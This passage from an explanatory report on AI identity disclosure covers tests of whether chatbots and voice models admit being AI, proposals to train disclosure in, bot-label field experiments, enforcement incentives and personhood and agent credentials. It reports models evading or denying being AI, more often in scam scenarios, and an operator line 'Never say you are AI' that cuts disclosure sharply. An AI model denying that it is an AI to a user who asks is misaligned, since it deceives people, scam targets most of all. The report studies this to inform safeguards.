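The 31% for direct questions may be a little low, because some people in the last group described what they would do ("I would ask if it was an AI") instead of writing the question. But everyone in the study was told to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and most people in ordinary conversations aren't. The scenario affected the choice of reply more than language or age did. People asked directly less often in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match.

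The researchers then asked 17 text models and six speech models the direct questions. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and no instruction about whether to reveal that it was an AI. Only an explicit statement counted as disclosure, so the failures include evasive answers as well as false claims to be human.

Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% for the text models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest, and from 10% to 57% for the speech models. Models from the same developer sometimes differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its GPT-5.1 86%. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation between answers than the choice of model did (26% versus 18% for text). With some wordings, even Haiku 4.5 disclosed less than half the time.

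Anyone repeating such a test should use many questions written by real people, because questions generated by a language model were much more alike, and a narrow set could make a model look better or worse than it is. Nobody had told the models to hide anything, but they disclosed less often in scenarios involving scams or other deception, where users most need an honest answer, than in customer service.

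The researchers also tested the three best text models and the three best speech models under different instructions. These models disclosed that they were AI 75% to 91% of the time without a role and 52% to 78% of the time with one. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" cut the rate to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% without a role to below 5% with the added sentence. Longer conversations had no consistent effect, and after 20 turns the same model might disclose more often in one scenario and less often in another.

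How much a user can learn from a denial depends on how often AI participants disclose. Suppose a user asks 100 AI participants and 100 people whether they are human, and all the people truthfully say yes. If 66% of the AI participants disclose, as Opus 4.6 did when playing a role, 134 participants don't say they are AI, and 34 of those (25%) are. If operators have told the models to hide that they are AI and only 5% disclose, the figure is 95 of 195 (49%). The user would then have learned almost nothing by asking, since half of the participants were AI to begin with.

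Developers have released newer models since these tests, so current rates may differ. An admission of being an AI is much stronger evidence than a denial, although people sometimes claim to be bots as a joke, as many players of *Human or Not?* did.

### Building the answer into the model

*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much of the *RealityTest* team, argues that developers should train models to identify themselves as AI whenever a user asks directly. It points out that operators can omit a label, and that a phone call may have nowhere to show one. Watermark checks need shared infrastructure and are difficult to run during a live call. Disclosure trained into a model would remain part of it wherever it was used, and users could check at any time by asking.

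Gausen and colleagues describe disclosure by the model itself as the only mechanism that an operator further down the chain can't remove alone. But their tests show that an operator's instructions can still suppress it in current models. They asked six text models whether they were AI, using 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions. As ordinary assistants, most of the models disclosed nearly every time. Giving them a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the rate to below 50% for most. When the instructions also said never to admit to being an AI, every model's rate fell below 1.5%. Even with an added instruction to always disclose when asked, the rate stayed below 25%.

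Gausen and colleagues therefore propose that developers reward honest answers about identity during training, and train models to follow an operator's instructions on style but not instructions to deny being an AI. They also suggest adding a filter that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to an AI and corrects a false answer. Developers already use these methods for other safety rules, but whether they would make disclosure reliable is still untested.

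One objection to disclosure is that people who use AI companions or interactive fiction may not want the character to step out of the story. Gausen and colleagues answer this by limiting disclosure to cases where the user directly asks whether they are talking to an AI or a human. A model may answer "yes" to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that is a role it can play, but not to "Are you a human?" Some cases are still awkward, such as a story in which one character asks another whether it is a robot. Interrupting such a story seems a minor drawback worth accepting, but a developer would have to decide how often the model should do it.

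Open-weight models are a more serious difficulty because anyone can download one and train it to stop disclosing that it is an AI, or delete the filter. Article 50 still applies to systems released under open-source licences, but the European Commission says it doesn't apply to a model released only as a component, because that isn't a complete AI system. The person who builds a bot from the model may then be the only one with a duty to disclose, and may also want to hide that the bot is an AI.

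Training could still prevent many accidental failures, such as a shop's chatbot that claims to be human because its instructions gave it a name and a friendly manner. Deceivers would also have to do more than add a sentence to the prompt. But training can't help people who never think to ask. Gausen and colleagues give the example of scammers who clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom.

### What a label does to behaviour

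Labelling an AI participant can change how people treat it. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards worth about a dollar each. Each award came with a message from either an account that looked human or one that was plainly a bot, whose messages began "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message either praised the user's logic, empathy or integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The experiment randomly divided 2,442 users among nine groups, including a control group that received nothing.

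Users were more likely to send a private reply, usually a thank-you, to the apparent human than to the bot. Awards didn't make people post more, whoever gave them. Users who received a lottery award from the bot posted less over the next 12 hours than the control group. This last result is weak because the researchers didn't correct for the many comparisons they made, and they had predicted that bots would do relatively well with lotteries.

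The difference in replies is better evidence of a label's negative effect, since the two accounts sent the same awards and nearly the same messages. But the messages were only one line long, and Oda and colleagues caution that bots that hold conversations may have more influence. They also cite earlier experiments in which people were more willing to pay to punish free riders they believed to be bots. An honestly labelled AI teammate might therefore receive less goodwill than an undisclosed one that behaves identically.

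In *Truth Sleuth & Trend Bender*, Logé and Ghori (2025) ran an openly labelled AI account that posted fact-checks under YouTube videos. YouTube removed many of the first comments, and the researchers suspected that the links or the AI label had triggered its spam filter. More comments got through after they left out the links and waited several hours between posts, while keeping the label, so the links or the pace were probably the main problem. One user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and didn't engage further. The researchers think the label put off others too, but they had no unlabelled account for comparison.

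Neither experiment tested whether a label protects the people who see it. Repeating the experiment by Yan and colleagues with half the AI teammates labelled would show whether a label reduces the harm done by contrarian teammates, and whether it also reduces the benefit of supportive ones.

### Rules that operators can break unseen

An operator who hides an AI participant avoids the cost of the label and, if nobody notices, the penalty too. Suppose a label would cost a seller $5 in lost sales per conversation, each conversation with a hidden AI counts as one violation of the BOT Act, and the state proves one violation in 1,000. With a fine of $2,500 per violation, the expected penalty is $2.50 per conversation, so the seller saves money by hiding the AI. Disclosure becomes cheaper only if the state can prove more than one violation in 500. In its analysis of AB 410, the California Assembly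 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that bad actors probably wouldn't disclose their bots.

Records held by the platform and the company hosting the model can be much stronger evidence than a detector's verdict. The hosting company may have stored the model's messages and the operator's instructions, including any order to deny being an AI. The platform has the messages the account posted. If the two sets of messages match, they show where the account's messages came from, and the instructions may also show the intent that the BOT Act requires.

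An investigator needs a reason to ask a company for conversation records, and the company has to have kept them. Keeping everyone's conversations in case one operator breaks the law is a considerable intrusion on privacy. An operator who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no conversation records with the model's developer.

A duty to design a product properly is much easier to enforce than a duty to use it honestly. A regulator can check whether a company's chatbot identifies itself by starting a conversation, looking for the notice and asking some of the questions from *RealityTest*, without having to find hidden bots. Article 50(1) is mostly a design duty, so regular testing could improve ordinary commercial products even if detectors never get any better. Such testing would reveal little about a bot that someone had built in secret to deceive people.

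### Proof that a person is behind an account

A platform can require people to prove that they are human instead of requiring AI participants to identify themselves. A deceptive operator then can't pass an AI off as human simply by staying silent.

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has no other credential from the same issuer. A typical design works like this:

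1. The issuer, such as a government office, checks the applicant's documents or meets them in person, and makes sure that they don't already have a credential.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret key, and the issuer certifies it.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows mathematically that it holds a certified key, without revealing which one.
4. The phone also gives the website a pseudonym, which is always the same for that website but different for every other. The website can therefore refuse a second account, but two websites can't compare pseudonyms to find out whether they share a user.

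The check shows that someone used a real person's credential to approve the account, but not who writes the posts. The credential's holder can give an AI control of the account immediately afterward.

The credential can limit how many accounts one person runs. Someone who wants 1,000 accounts on a website would need credentials from 1,000 people, whereas now they may need only 1,000 email addresses. How much this helps depends on how easily they could buy or borrow credentials, and people already offer survey accounts for sale. Some attacks need few accounts anyway. By Westwood's estimates, changing the apparent leader in a close national poll would take no more than a few dozen credentials, plus extra ones for accounts that the poll didn't select.

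Credentials also create problems for honest users. The issuer knows who its applicants are, even if website operators don't. People without documents or a suitable phone may be unable to get a credential, and someone who loses theirs could lose access to every website that requires one. Allowing several issuers would make access easier, but one person could then collect a credential from each.

Platforms can also run their own checks, which vary in what they prove:

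| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a phone number | Someone controls the number | One person may have many numbers | The platform can link the account to a number |
| Unlocking a phone with a face or fingerprint | Someone was probably holding the phone | Who it was, and what runs the account afterwards | Little privacy, but it requires a suitable device |
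| Government ID with a live photo | A particular person took part in the check | Whether that person runs the account | The company doing the check learns their identity, and people without ID can't pass |

Reddit's 2026 scheme spares most people the trouble by checking only some users, but its success depends on how well Reddit detects which accounts to check. Sun and colleagues note that Reddit is committed to letting its users stay anonymous or use pseudonyms, so requiring ID from everyone would be a big change.

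Another way to limit the burden is to check only influential accounts. A 2024 California bill, SB 1228, counted a user as highly influential if more than 100,000 people had seen their content within seven days, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. This threshold applied to the combined audience of all accounts that one user controlled, so a user couldn't legally have avoided it by dividing an audience among many small bots. But the platform would have had to discover that the same user controlled them. A notice that a user was unauthenticated would have appeared for at least two seconds before the rest of the post, and readers could have chosen not to see posts from such users.

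### Registered identities for agents

AI agents can carry credentials too. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an agent that deals with people, for example to make bookings or negotiate contracts, must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't predict when its agent will meet a person must design the agent to identify itself whenever such an encounter is reasonably likely. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* argues that the guidelines go beyond the AI Act, because the Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, while the guidelines include agents that are merely capable of it. A court might therefore interpret the disclosure requirement more narrowly.

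An agent's statement about whom it represents is only as reliable as its instructions. The guidelines suggest making the statement verifiable through the EU's digital identity wallets, which store signed electronic statements, or through similar wallets proposed for businesses. A hotel that receives a booking request could then check that a known person or company had authorised the agent to make it, and would know whom to hold responsible if something went wrong.

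A valid credential would show that someone had registered the agent and given it certain powers, but not whether the agent was acting within its instructions or whether a person was steering it, as people seemed to do with many accounts on Moltbook.

Naming the person behind an agent also reduces that person's privacy. Someone who sends an agent to ask about a medical appointment or a job might not want to be named at first contact. A credential could instead confirm that a responsible person exists and reveal the name only in a dispute, but then somebody would have to hold the names and decide when to release them. Registration could also burden hobbyists and small developers, depending on what it costs.

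A missing agent credential doesn't show that an account is human, because a covert agent would not present one. A platform could treat accounts without an agent credential as human only if it also required proof of identity from the people behind them. Even then, a verified person could let an unregistered agent take over the account.
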